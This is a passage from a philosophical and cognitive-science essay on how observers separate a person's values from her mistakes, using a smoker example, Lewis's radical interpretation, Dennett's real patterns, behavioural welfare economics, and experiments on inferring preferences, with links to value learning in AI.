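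Some critics of mindshaping doubt that the original problem was so hard. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* argues that people can be entitled to an ordinary belief about someone's mind without ruling out every alternative, just as they can trust their eyesight without being able to show it is reliable. This is a good reply to the claim that mindreading would take too long without shaping, but it doesn't answer the theorem, because it depends on people's judgements being reliable, and behaviour alone cannot establish that they are.

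### Conformity and the expected reason

Norms can also hide a person's values. Suppose the smoker is at a dinner where everyone would disapprove if she smoked, and their disapproval would lower her utility by five units. Her friend thinks it equally likely that she values smoking one unit more or one unit less than abstaining, and he assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1.

| What the friend sees | His confidence that she values abstaining more, without disapproval | The same, with disapproval |
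|---|---|---|
| She abstains | 73% | 50.4% |
| She smokes | 27% | 12% |

If others disapprove of smoking, she has at least a 98% chance of abstaining, whichever she values more. The friend can therefore predict her behaviour almost perfectly, but he learns almost nothing about her values when she abstains. He learns a good deal if she smokes anyway, but that will rarely happen. Andrews gives a similar example of a boy who goes to church with his mother. The boy may want to please her or to avoid hell, and his attendance fits both motives.

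People also conform in what they say. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people who privately disliked their governments had followed the script and supported them in public, so each of them underestimated how many others felt the same. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whom the Cognition and Culture essay quotes, compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside.

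Scripts can also mislead, because they give the expected reason for an action, which may not be the real one. A diner who forgot to pay will apologise and say that she forgot, but a thief caught at the door will probably say the same, because she knows the script too. Apperly and colleagues accept that scripts help people think of plausible explanations, but warn that relying on them too much causes systematic bias and that scripts are too general to explain how people interpret a particular case.

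Smokers also have a script, in which they want to quit and find it hard. It fits about two in three American smokers, if the survey answers were sincere. McGeer could reply that friends who hold a smoker to the script may help make it true of her, and they might if she is undecided. But a smoker who has privately decided that cigarettes are worth the risk can avoid an argument by saying she wishes she could stop, and her friends will go on hiding her cigarettes.

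## The view that there is no hidden fact to discover

Some philosophers deny that a person's values are hidden facts. On their view, someone values her health if the best overall interpretation of her includes valuing her health, and there is nothing further to find out. Yet a smoker who tells her friends she wishes she could stop, while privately thinking cigarettes are worth the risk, seems to have hidden values that everyone around her has missed.

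Her friends can still be wrong on this view, because they haven't heard what she tells her sister, and an interpretation that took it into account would be better than theirs. But suppose an interpreter knew everything she did, everything she would do and everything that happened in her brain, and found the interpretation that made the best sense of it all. On this view, it would be pointless to ask whether she *really* had the values in that interpretation. This makes Theorem 1 less worrying. Many decompositions reproduce her policy, but an interpretation also has to make sense of her as a person, and the principles for doing that are part of what "value" means.

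### Translation and charity

The view grew out of W. V. Quine's work on language, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits equally well, because nobody sees a whole rabbit without seeing part of one. Quine thought that physical facts fix all the other facts, and that the relevant ones here concern observable behaviour. Since these facts fit both translations equally well, he concluded that there is no fact about which is correct, not that the translator lacks the evidence to find it. Someone who reasoned the same way about Theorem 1 would conclude that there is no fact about whether the smoker values her health.

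Quine's student Donald Davidson agreed that rival interpretations would always remain, but thought there were still facts about what people mean. Suppose someone calls emeralds blue. She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. An interpreter can make any meaning fit her words by adjusting the beliefs he attributes to her, much as an observer can make any reward function fit a person's behavior by adjusting the planner. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that her beliefs and desires are broadly like his own, and then works out what she means.

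Davidson compared the remaining choices to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works well for doubling every reward and halving β, but less well for the negated explanation, on which the smoker wants to be ill. Someone who switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius also converts the thermostat setting, so the room stays equally warm. A helper who switched to the negated explanation would start harming the smoker unless he also reversed what he counted as help. This problem doesn't arise for an interpreter who follows the principle of charity, because he rejects that explanation.

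### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means. He asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them in practice. He answered with six principles drawn from common sense, which he thought implicitly define belief, desire and meaning. On his view, states that did not more or less conform to these principles would not count as Karl's desires.

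| Principle | What it requires | Accounts of the smoker it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what the interpreter would in his place | Indifferent, greedy, anti-greedy and negated |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Anti-greedy and negated, and arguably indifferent |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say only what is true, and expects the same of others | Indifferent and greedy |
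| Generativity | Finite and preferably simple rules give the meanings of his sentences | Accounts on which her words change meaning from day to day |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | Indifferent |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same in his language and the interpreter's | None by itself |

Charity is the main principle that rules out these accounts of the smoker. Lewis's version allows for differences in evidence and upbringing, so Karl may like raw eel when the interpreter doesn't. But their desires should come, at least approximately, from the same basic values. The indifferent smoker has no values, and the negated and anti-greedy smokers want the opposite of what they pursue. The greedy smoker values each thing she does only because she does it, and her friends don't share that value.

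Rationalization is less helpful than it sounds. Lewis hoped to state it in terms of decision theory, so that whatever Karl does has at least as much expected utility as any of his other options. The anti-greedy smoker fails this test, but the greedy smoker passes. The indifferent smoker also passes, because all her options are worth zero, although she has no reason to choose any of them. The sensible explanation does worse than the greedy and indifferent ones because, according to it, she smokes against her own interests most days. The negated explanation accounts for those days, since smoking is reasonable if she wants to be ill, but it fails on the rest of her life, in which she looks before crossing the road and takes medicine for infections.

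Truthfulness counts against the greedy account because, on that account, a smoker who says "I wish I could stop" does not wish to stop. But it does not exclude the negated account if the interpreter may also change what her words mean. If her "want" means "want to avoid", she is telling the truth when she says she wants to stop. Generativity would count against an irregular change, such as reversing "want" only on some days, but it does not prevent this one, which is simple and applies to all her sentences.

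Lewis's Manifestation principle implies that when the smoker protests that she cares about things, she normally believes it. An account on which she is indifferent would therefore make her wrong about her whole life. Lewis thought there should be a similar principle for desires but did not see how to state it. Under his Triangle Principle, an interpreter who translates one of her desires as a wish to quit cannot then deny, in his own words, that she has that wish.

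Lewis could therefore accept Theorem 1, which requires only that a planner and a reward function reproduce the policy. If someone showed that two very different interpretations satisfied all six principles perfectly, he would conclude that a principle was missing. But he accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all six, and that different compromises may then be equally good. One of his examples was "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". The smoker may be another, because the greedy account satisfies Rationalization best and the sensible account satisfies Charity best.

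Charity also depends on who is interpreting. Lewis anticipated the complaint that an interpreter has only his own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair reply to someone who wants an interpreter with no values, but it is less convincing when interpreters disagree. Contented smokers and lifelong non-smokers could each apply the principle properly and reach different conclusions about the same woman. Allowing for her upbringing would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

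### Patterns and noise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that depends less on the interpreter's own values. His "intentional stance" means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for describing real forces even though nobody could find one by taking an object apart. The intentional stance works because behaviour contains patterns, and a pattern is real if it can be described in less space than a full list of the data.

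Dennett illustrates this with printed frames of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Five bars, with these exceptions" takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many, and for many purposes "five bars with 25% noise" is enough. "She wants to be healthy, but she slips" and "she likes smoking, but has attacks of guilt" are descriptions of the same kind.

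Two such descriptions may do equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly and dismiss their failures as noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, with no regularity that would help either improve. Even if they disagree about whether she will take her own life, Dennett thinks the outcome need not show whose interpretation was better overall. They disagree about which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise, and no deeper fact settles it. He therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, because the two interpretations differ in substance.

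Brown's and Jones's interpretations are rough and make different predictions, whereas the decompositions in Theorem 1 all predict exactly the same behaviour. Dennett's test therefore cannot use predictions to choose among the decompositions, and choosing by simplicity has the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Dennett says that an observer may choose between equally good patterns on practical grounds, so the choice can depend on what the interpretation is for.

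### Predicting someone and helping them

Armstrong makes this dependence explicit. He contrasts the intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, with a "preference stance", which they take to learn what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. An assumption that is good enough for prediction may be wrong about what the person wants. A shopkeeper deciding how many packets to order can reasonably assume that the smoker simply likes cigarettes, but a friend who assumed the same might give her a carton for her birthday even if she wanted to quit.

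Theorem 1 shows that the shopkeeper's forecasts, however accurate, are compatible with any reward function, so they do not support the friend's decision. Similarly, Gruber and Koszegi's two models of smoking shared predictions but implied different taxes.

Lewis could reject Armstrong's claim that an AI could conclude that everyone is fully rational without being wrong about any fact. He could say that common-sense principles such as Charity define what a desire is, so the AI is either wrong about what people desire or using "desire" to mean something else. But this makes little practical difference to someone building the AI, because good predictions are not enough to supply these principles, whether they are part of a definition, as Lewis holds, or normative assumptions, as Armstrong holds.

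### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar dispute. They traditionally measured people's welfare by their choices, but choices can conflict. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price was the mistake.

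Many behavioural economists try to correct such mistakes through preference purification, which means working out what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts choices, but the economists assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences without describing any mental process that would produce them.

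Infante and colleagues ask readers to imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently, and they ask whether SuperReasoner would be immune to this. If the display simply makes cake more appealing, Joe has made no error of reasoning, so better reasoning would not tell him how much he "really" wants it.

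In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid the problem by defining welfare directly in terms of choice, without looking for true preferences. Roughly, *x* is better for someone than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the smoker chooses cigarettes on weekdays and abstinence on Sundays, this rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard some choices, such as those made under temptation. But they point out that someone else might instead discard choices made in advance, on the grounds that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. They accept that the pattern of choices cannot settle which ones to discard.

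Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal what makes someone better off. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives the example of a man who always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize. Offering to let someone else decide for him would not reveal this, because he would feel guilty about accepting the offer.

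Defenders of purification reply that it does not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that a structural notion of rationality makes such an agent unnecessary. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks purified preferences are most plausibly those a person ought to have, given her actual desires, and would have if she were rational. They need not already exist in her head.

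Thoma argues that a person's desires may not determine what her purified preferences are. Someone choosing a flat might prefer a medium-sized one to a small one, a large one to the medium-sized one, and the small one to the large one, because the flats also differ in commute and closeness to nature. The standard theory requires her to change at least one of these preferences but doesn't say which. A smoker may never have decided how much enjoyment would make up for a given risk to her health. Until she does, there may be no purified preference to find. Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can allow for this, because it doesn't have to rank every pair of options.

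Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about reward functions. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health, beauty and helpfulness that both describe and evaluate. In their model, a person first judges her options by each concept separately, then weighs the judgements against each other where she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving somewhere materially secure but without political freedom may be unable to say that either option is better or that they are equally good. A single reward function would misrepresent her, because it always implies a ranking or a tie.

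Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that observers might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by treating apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort, and by giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This approach resembles Lewis's Rationalization Principle with an allowance for mistakes. It would count against a planner that spends effort finding the worst option, and it would favour the smoker's Sunday decisions if she thinks longer on Sundays. That last result depends on the assumption that longer thought is a better guide to her values.

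### Values as facts about the brain

Realists about values think there is more to discover than the best interpretation. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and cites a large body of neuroscience research as evidence that brains compute the expected value of outcomes in a common currency. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to fail to distinguish the brain's basic evaluation of an experience from the experience's total value, which includes the value of what the brain expects to follow.

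If the realists are right, the correct decomposition is the one that the brain implements. The degenerate explanations are then false even though they predict everything correctly. Similarly, it would be wrong to say that a pocket calculator looks up sums in a long list, even if such a list would give the same answers. Everyone could agree about the smoker, even after careful reflection, and still be wrong.

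Dennett describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as a strong realist, who holds that the neat pattern in people's behaviour comes from an equally neat process in the brain, with noise added later. Dennett shows that a neat pattern can have a messier origin. He starts with dots scattered most densely around five positions, then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots and gives them all the majority colour. Sharp-edged bars gradually appear, although no step draws a bar. He thinks language has a similar effect on minds. When someone asks the smoker whether she wants to quit, she can answer yes or no, but her brain state may be far less definite than either answer.

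The smoker's brain may not contain a separate planner and reward function. Bernheim notes that people can make systematic choices by following a procedure, such as a checklist, without having any coherent objective. In that case, looking for true preferences is futile. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that habits can guide behaviour without the brain explicitly representing values, although an observer can still interpret those habits in terms of what the person values. If the smoker lights up after every coffee out of habit, the process that causes her to do so may involve neither a love of nicotine nor an overridden wish to be healthy.

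Even if a brain did divide neatly into parts, we would still have to interpret them, as with Alice's program in the poker example. A circuit that assigns a high reward to nicotine could represent one of the smoker's values or be the source of her temptation.

Lewis later offered a way to combine mechanism and interpretation in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). A hardware state in a pocket calculator counts as storing a particular number because of what that state does in calculators of that model generally. It still counts as storing that number in a faulty calculator where it no longer does the same job. Similarly, a state of the smoker's brain might be a wish to be healthy because that state makes most people look after themselves, even if it rarely affects what she does. This makes her values depend partly on what other people are like. It also requires deciding whom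 to compare her with, since the same state might do one thing in most humans and another in most heavy smokers. Lewis accepted that if the comparisons conflict and nothing favours one of them, her desires are indeterminate.

### What "accurate" could mean

A realist holds that a judgement about the smoker is accurate if it matches what is going on inside her, whatever anyone thinks. Lewis instead counts it as accurate if it belongs to the interpretation that best fits all the facts. Her friends can still all be wrong, because they may not know the facts or may reason badly. But Lewis thought that people share the principles of interpretation, so it is hard to see how they could all be wrong if they knew every relevant fact and applied those principles correctly. On his view, accuracy is therefore close to what people would agree on after fully informed reflection.

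The two views therefore give agreement different weight as evidence. If a hundred well-informed people carefully consider the smoker and reach the same verdict, a follower of Lewis can count that as good evidence that they are right. A realist also needs a reason to think that their shared way of judging matches how the smoker's mind works. On Dennett's view, the hundred might split evenly without either half being wrong. If her desires are as confused as those of Lewis's thief, there may be no accurate answer yet about whether she wants to quit, but a friend holding her cigarettes still has to decide whether to give them back.

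## Whether people tell mistakes from preferences

A friend deciding whether to return the smoker's cigarettes or keep them is deciding whether to treat her smoking as a preference or a mistake. All the views so far rest on the assumption that people draw this distinction, but they might not. An observer could manage most of the time by assuming that people do roughly what they want and that anything odd is due to chance. Experiments can test this, because an observer who allows for particular kinds of mistake will sometimes draw different conclusions from the same choices than one who attributes all odd behavior to chance.

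### Sweets and electric shocks

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 undergraduates a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice that someone else had made from between one and five options. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of sweets, and for the other 42, they were sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body. The chosen option always included a particular item, X. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, with the shocks, could tolerate it.

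Some of the cards are easy to place. Someone who takes X when four other single sweets are on offer probably likes X. Someone who takes a bag of four sweets that includes X over a bag of one may just want more sweets.

Jern and colleagues' model adds up the values of the items in each option, assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's values from their choice. In a simplified example, each sweet is worth 1 or 2 to the person, and the observer starts out 40% confident that X is worth 2.

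| What the person chose | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X and A, rather than X and B | 40% |
| X and A, rather than B | 45% |
| X, rather than A | 51% |
| X, rather than A or B | 56% |

The first choice gives no evidence about whether the person likes X, because they would have got X either way. Choosing X is stronger evidence that the person likes it when X comes alone, and stronger still when they passed up more alternatives.

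The researchers compared the students' order with four rules for ranking the cards. Two use the whole Bayesian calculation, and the other two use only part of it. A correlation of 1 would mean that a rule put the cards in exactly the students' average order.

| Rule for ranking the choices | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| The inferred value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The probability that X is the person's favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
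| How probable the choice would be if X were the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How surprising the choice is, whatever the person likes | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The third rule does badly because it ignores other explanations. If there is only one bag, everyone is certain to take it, whether or not they love X.

According to older theories in social psychology, observers use rules of thumb, such as counting what the person gave up. Jern and colleagues built a rival model from ten such features and fitted it to the students' rankings. For the sweets, this model did worse than the Bayesian model even with all ten features. On cards it had not been fitted to, its average correlation with the students was 0.77, against 0.98 for the Bayesian model, which had no fitted parameters. The results for the shocks were less clear. A single feature described 21 of the 39 students in the analysis better than the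 Bayesian model did, though not the same feature for every student. A version of the rival model designed to avoid overfitting did almost as well as the Bayesian model, at 0.88 against 0.90.

A second experiment, with 160 people online, tested a case that the rules of thumb could not decide. Rachel takes X when she could have had C or E. Lee takes X and A together when he could have had B and C, or D and E. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but he also got something besides X, which suggests that he likes it less. With the values from the simplified example, the Bayesian calculation gives a 56% chance that X is worth 2 to Rachel and a 54% chance for Lee. Participants also slightly favoured Rachel as the one who likes X more.

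In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues tested whether observers expect others to always take the best option. If so, observers would learn nothing new from seeing someone choose X over A a second time. All 30 participants judged eight pairs of choices, including pairs that differed only in how often the person had repeated a choice, and on average they treated repetition as further evidence. In the simplified example, three choices of X over A raise the probability that X is worth 2 to about 70%.

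People are good at inferring preferences by inverting a model of a roughly rational chooser, but it is less clear that they allow for mistakes. Someone who likes X may pass it up once by mistake, or because she was counting calories or wanted a change, and noisy rationality covers both explanations. The task also gave the students no way to call a choice a mistake. One card showed a person accepting two shocks when one was available. Under the model, this is evidence that the person can tolerate both shocks, and the students could only say how strong that evidence was. If they had been free to comment, they might have questioned whether the person had understood the instructions.

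### A tempting shop on the route

Evans and colleagues gave their participants more freedom. In their experiments, participants see someone walking through a small town to get lunch. The town has two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the farther donut branch on the way. This is odd whatever she wanted. If she wanted donuts, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

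Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Suppose donuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café is worth 19, and she divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. The nearer donut branch is four minutes away, the farther branch five, and the café seven.

| Where Alice is | Nearer donut branch | Farther donut branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 10/6 ≈ 1.7 | 19/8 ≈ 2.4 |
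| Four minutes later, beside the farther branch | Behind her | 10/2 = 5.0 | 19/4 ≈ 4.8 |

Alice sets out for the café but ends up with donuts. With these distances, the explanation works only if the café is worth between 16 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the farther one. An observer who accepts the explanation can therefore infer that Alice values the café more than donuts, and roughly how much more.

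Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own future choices correctly. She knows she would give in on Alice's route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop. If the longer route takes eight minutes, the café is worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1 to her at the start, still more than the nearer donut branch.

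The model also allows for false beliefs. It represents the walker's beliefs as a probability for each possible state of the town, such as the noodle shop being open, and she plans using those probabilities. Beth's longer route leads past the noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, wrongly believed it was open, and then settled for the café. From a walk, the model computes the joint probability of the walker's tastes, her beliefs, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own discounting, and how noisy her choices are.

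In the first experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go directly to the café twice. They then rated several explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. Other people had often written these explanations in a pilot study, so the idea of temptation didn't come only from the researchers.

Participants suggested temptation less often when they knew nothing about the walker's tastes and had to write their own explanations. The 31 people who saw Alice's walk and the 40 who saw Beth's more often mentioned a preference or a false belief, such as that Alice liked the farther branch better or didn't know about the nearer one. The model ranked the explanations similarly, with the same top three as the participants for each walk. It gave temptation a lower score because temptation requires a narrow range of values, such as the 16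 to 20 for Alice's café.

The last experiment is the closest to the smoker's case. Fifty people watched the same walker three times. She ate donuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. An observer who just counted choices would conclude that she prefers donuts, and a version of the model without temptation gave the same result. The full model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants said she does.

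The two percentages measure different things. The 59% is how confident a single observer should be, given the model's assumptions, while the 54% is the share of people who chose one of the two answers. The margin of error is seven points, so the participants may have been evenly divided. The result is good evidence that many people discount what someone usually does when they can see that the person was tempted, but it provides little evidence that they agree on when to do so.

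### Plans that fail

People also fail to get what they want because they don't think far enough ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using mazes like the ones in which Ying and colleagues' players collected gems. Each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key too early can lock itself out for good.

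The agent in their model plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that plan and then plans again. It occasionally makes a move it did not intend. In a second task, where it stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, it can also get the goal wrong and aim for "paer" instead of "pear". The main alternative was a model that plans perfectly across the whole maze and errs only through noise in its moves.

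In one maze, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the two others it could have picked up, and gets stuck at the second. Most participants inferred that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never get there. The rival model shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could get without a key. The model made a similar error when the agent was spelling words with blocks. When the agent had spelled "paer", people thought the intended word was "pear", but the model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

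The full model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 participants across 16 mazes, and at 0.86 with those of 27 participants for the blocks. The rival model did surprisingly well on the blocks when the agent's bad plans added only one or two moves, presumably because noise can account for such a short detour.

The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed a mistake in each of the last two clips they saw. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the mazes and 70% with the blocks. People correctly identified unintended moves with the blocks only 20% of the time, but they had still worked out what the agent was trying to do. People can evidently correct for an error without being able to say what it was, so asking them to list the errors they know about would underestimate the range of errors they correct for.

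Participants knew that the agent wanted one of three gems or one of five words, so a move that served none of these had to be a mistake. The smoker's friends lack this advantage because they have no list of her possible goals that excludes smoking.

### Cost, skill and knowledge

A related line of research looks at how observers separate what someone wants from what it costs her to get it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that from a young age people expect others to weigh rewards against costs:

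utility = reward − cost

They describe this as people's theory of how others act, which may differ from how people do act. In one of their experiments, five-year-olds met a puppet who liked crackers more than cookies and another who liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one who preferred crackers. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but only that one had taken the snack it liked less.

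*The naïve utility calculus* presents a model that infers costs and rewards together from how agents move through complex scenes. The model fitted people's judgements better than models that infer only a goal.

Skill is easier to study in adults when there is a right answer to check. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, told participants whether someone had solved one sum within 30 seconds and asked whether that person would solve 14 others. The average predictions of the 224 participants analysed accounted for 74% of the variation in how often people who had passed or failed the first sum solved the others. A Bayesian model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between skill and difficulty, accounted for 89% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 59% and 39% for two rules of thumb. Participants who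 were bad at arithmetic predicted about as well as the rest.

In a second study, 354 participants learned whether the person had been working to a limit of 20 or 40 seconds. They seem to have ignored the limit, although solving a sum under the shorter one should count for more. By contrast, Gates and colleagues' viewers did use timing when they judged preferences.

These arithmetic studies show that people have a good sense of how ability affects success, but everyone in them was presumably trying. A pupil who fails a test may lack the skill or may not have cared about it, and telling these apart takes the kind of reasoning the five-year-olds did about the crackers.

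People also consider what someone knew when they judge how much that person cares about others. In *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023), one person takes some treats from a shared supply and a second person gets what is left. Participants judged how much the first person cared about others. Taking the cupcakes looks selfish if she knew that the next person loved cupcakes, and much less so if she had no idea. Models that left out what she knew could not explain participants' judgements. When participants were told how much she cared, they used her choice to work out what she had known.

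All these inferences need a starting assumption. Someone who walks for an hour to a café may want the coffee enough to put up with the walk, or may love walking and not care about coffee. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that one action can be broken down into costs and rewards in several ways. They suggest that people by default treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and consider alternatives only when this fails. That default is a small example of the extra information that observers must have, according to Theorem 1.

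### Mistakes that are hard to see

Most of the errors that psychologists have documented are of another kind. One is anchoring on irrelevant numbers. Another is framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. Probability weighting means treating some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Ho and Griffiths show how probability weighting changes the noisy-choice formula for gambles:

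P(gamble) ∝ exp(Σ *w*(*p*) × *u*(*x*))

Here *u*(*x*) is the value of outcome *x*, and *w*(*p*) is the weight a person gives to its probability *p*. For someone without this bias, *w*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose a woman treats a 1% chance as if it were 5%. A 1% chance of winning $100 then seems worth $5 to her, so she pays $3 for a lottery ticket. She also pays $3 for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $100. On average, each purchase leaves her $2 worse off. A neighbour who has never heard of probability weighting will probably mistake this one error for two preferences, a taste for gambling and a desire to feel safe. He can't easily blame ignorance of the odds either, because they are printed on the ticket.

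Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, think that real observers are like this neighbour. In a collection of 9,831 choices between gambles, they found that people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with picking the gamble that pays more on average. They argue that people still interpret others' choices as if those others were rational, and cite Jern and colleagues' experiments. The best language model's inferences in those experiments correlated at 0.97 with the students'.

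The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments with sweets and shocks involved no probabilities, so they can't show how people interpret someone who misjudges a probability. The figure of 0.48 also exaggerates how irrational people are, since someone who dislikes risk can reasonably turn down the gamble that pays more on average. A direct test would show observers the gambles that others had taken and ask what those people valued. Ordinary observers may also know something about how people treat losses. Jern and colleagues' model fitted less well for shocks than for sweets, and they suggest that people may reason differently about others' choices when the outcomes are bad. Alanqary and colleagues say it is an open question which cognitive limitations people grasp intuitively.

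Still, there is good reason to expect observers to miss anchoring and framing, because people miss them in themselves. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to see biases in others more than in themselves. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how a bias could have affected them. Pronin later proposed that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, and find nothing because bias mostly works outside awareness.

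An observer who simulates others with her own mind will have the same trouble. Suppose she writes down the last two digits of her social security number, which are high, and then judges a bottle of wine to be worth $30. To her, this feels like liking the wine. If she sees a man with similar digits bid $30, his bid will seem natural to her, and she will conclude that he likes the wine too. Her own anchoring helps her predict his bid but keeps her from noticing the bias in it.

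The bias blind spot also suggests that people can conceive of such errors in others. Participants who read a description of a bias were quite willing to attribute it to the average American. But recognising a bias from its description is easier than inferring it from what somebody does. None of the participants in the experiments on lunch, mazes or treats had to identify a bias of this kind unaided.

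### A short list of planners

For each error that people do allow for, they have an idea of what would make it go away.

| Source of error | What it is supposed to affect | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | What she believes | Telling her the facts |
| Lack of skill | What she can do, or how hard it is for her | Practice or help |
| Bad planning | How far ahead she looks | Time to think |
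| Drunkenness | How well she carries out her plans | Waiting until morning |
| Temptation | How much weight she gives to what is close | Moving it out of reach |

The experiments support every row except drunkenness, which is one of Armstrong's examples and the clearest illustration of why such a list is useful. Observers see the same person drunk and sober, and if they assume that her values are much the same in both states, the difference in her behavior must come from her planner. This is close to the experiment that Kokotajlo's physicists could run and the smoker's friends seemingly could not, in which one part changes while the other stays fixed. But the inference depends on that assumption, and someone who believed that drink reveals what people really want would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evening.

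Anchoring can't be switched off like this in ordinary life. Some number is nearly always nearby when people decide what to pay, and nobody sees what the same buyer would have bid without it. Psychologists found the effect by giving different numbers to different people and comparing the averages, which a friend watching one person can't do. This may be why anchoring isn't on the list, although nobody has shown that the list came about this way.

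The problem in Theorem 1 becomes manageable if an observer considers only a short list of folk planners, because her Bayesian calculation then sums over only those. The indifferent and negated planners aren't on her list, so she never has to rule them out. Two observers who share a list and weight it similarly will often agree. When they disagree, as over the walker who ate donuts twice, they can at least say what they disagree about and watch what the walker does when the donut shop is closed.

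The short list also has a drawback, because the observer gives any planner missing from it a probability of zero, and no amount of observed behaviour can change that. She then has to explain the effects of the missing error in some other way. She treats irregular effects as noise, but she is likely to treat systematic ones as part of what the person wants, as the neighbour did with the lottery ticket. In that case, more observation makes her more confident in the wrong answer, just as five cigarettes nearly convinced the smoker's friend that she valued smoking when he hadn't allowed for temptation.

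People can learn to look for more kinds of mistakes, such as anchoring, by reading about them. But they will probably look harder at others than at themselves, and they still have to decide that what they find is an error. Suppose a doctor tells the smoker that nine in ten people who smoke as she does never get lung cancer, and she keeps smoking. Another doctor tells her that one in ten do, and she throws her cigarettes away. Both doctors gave her the same fact, though her friends may say that the second finally got through to her. An observer who knows about framing would have to ask which of her two decisions to discount.

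## Whether people's inferences are accurate or merely shared

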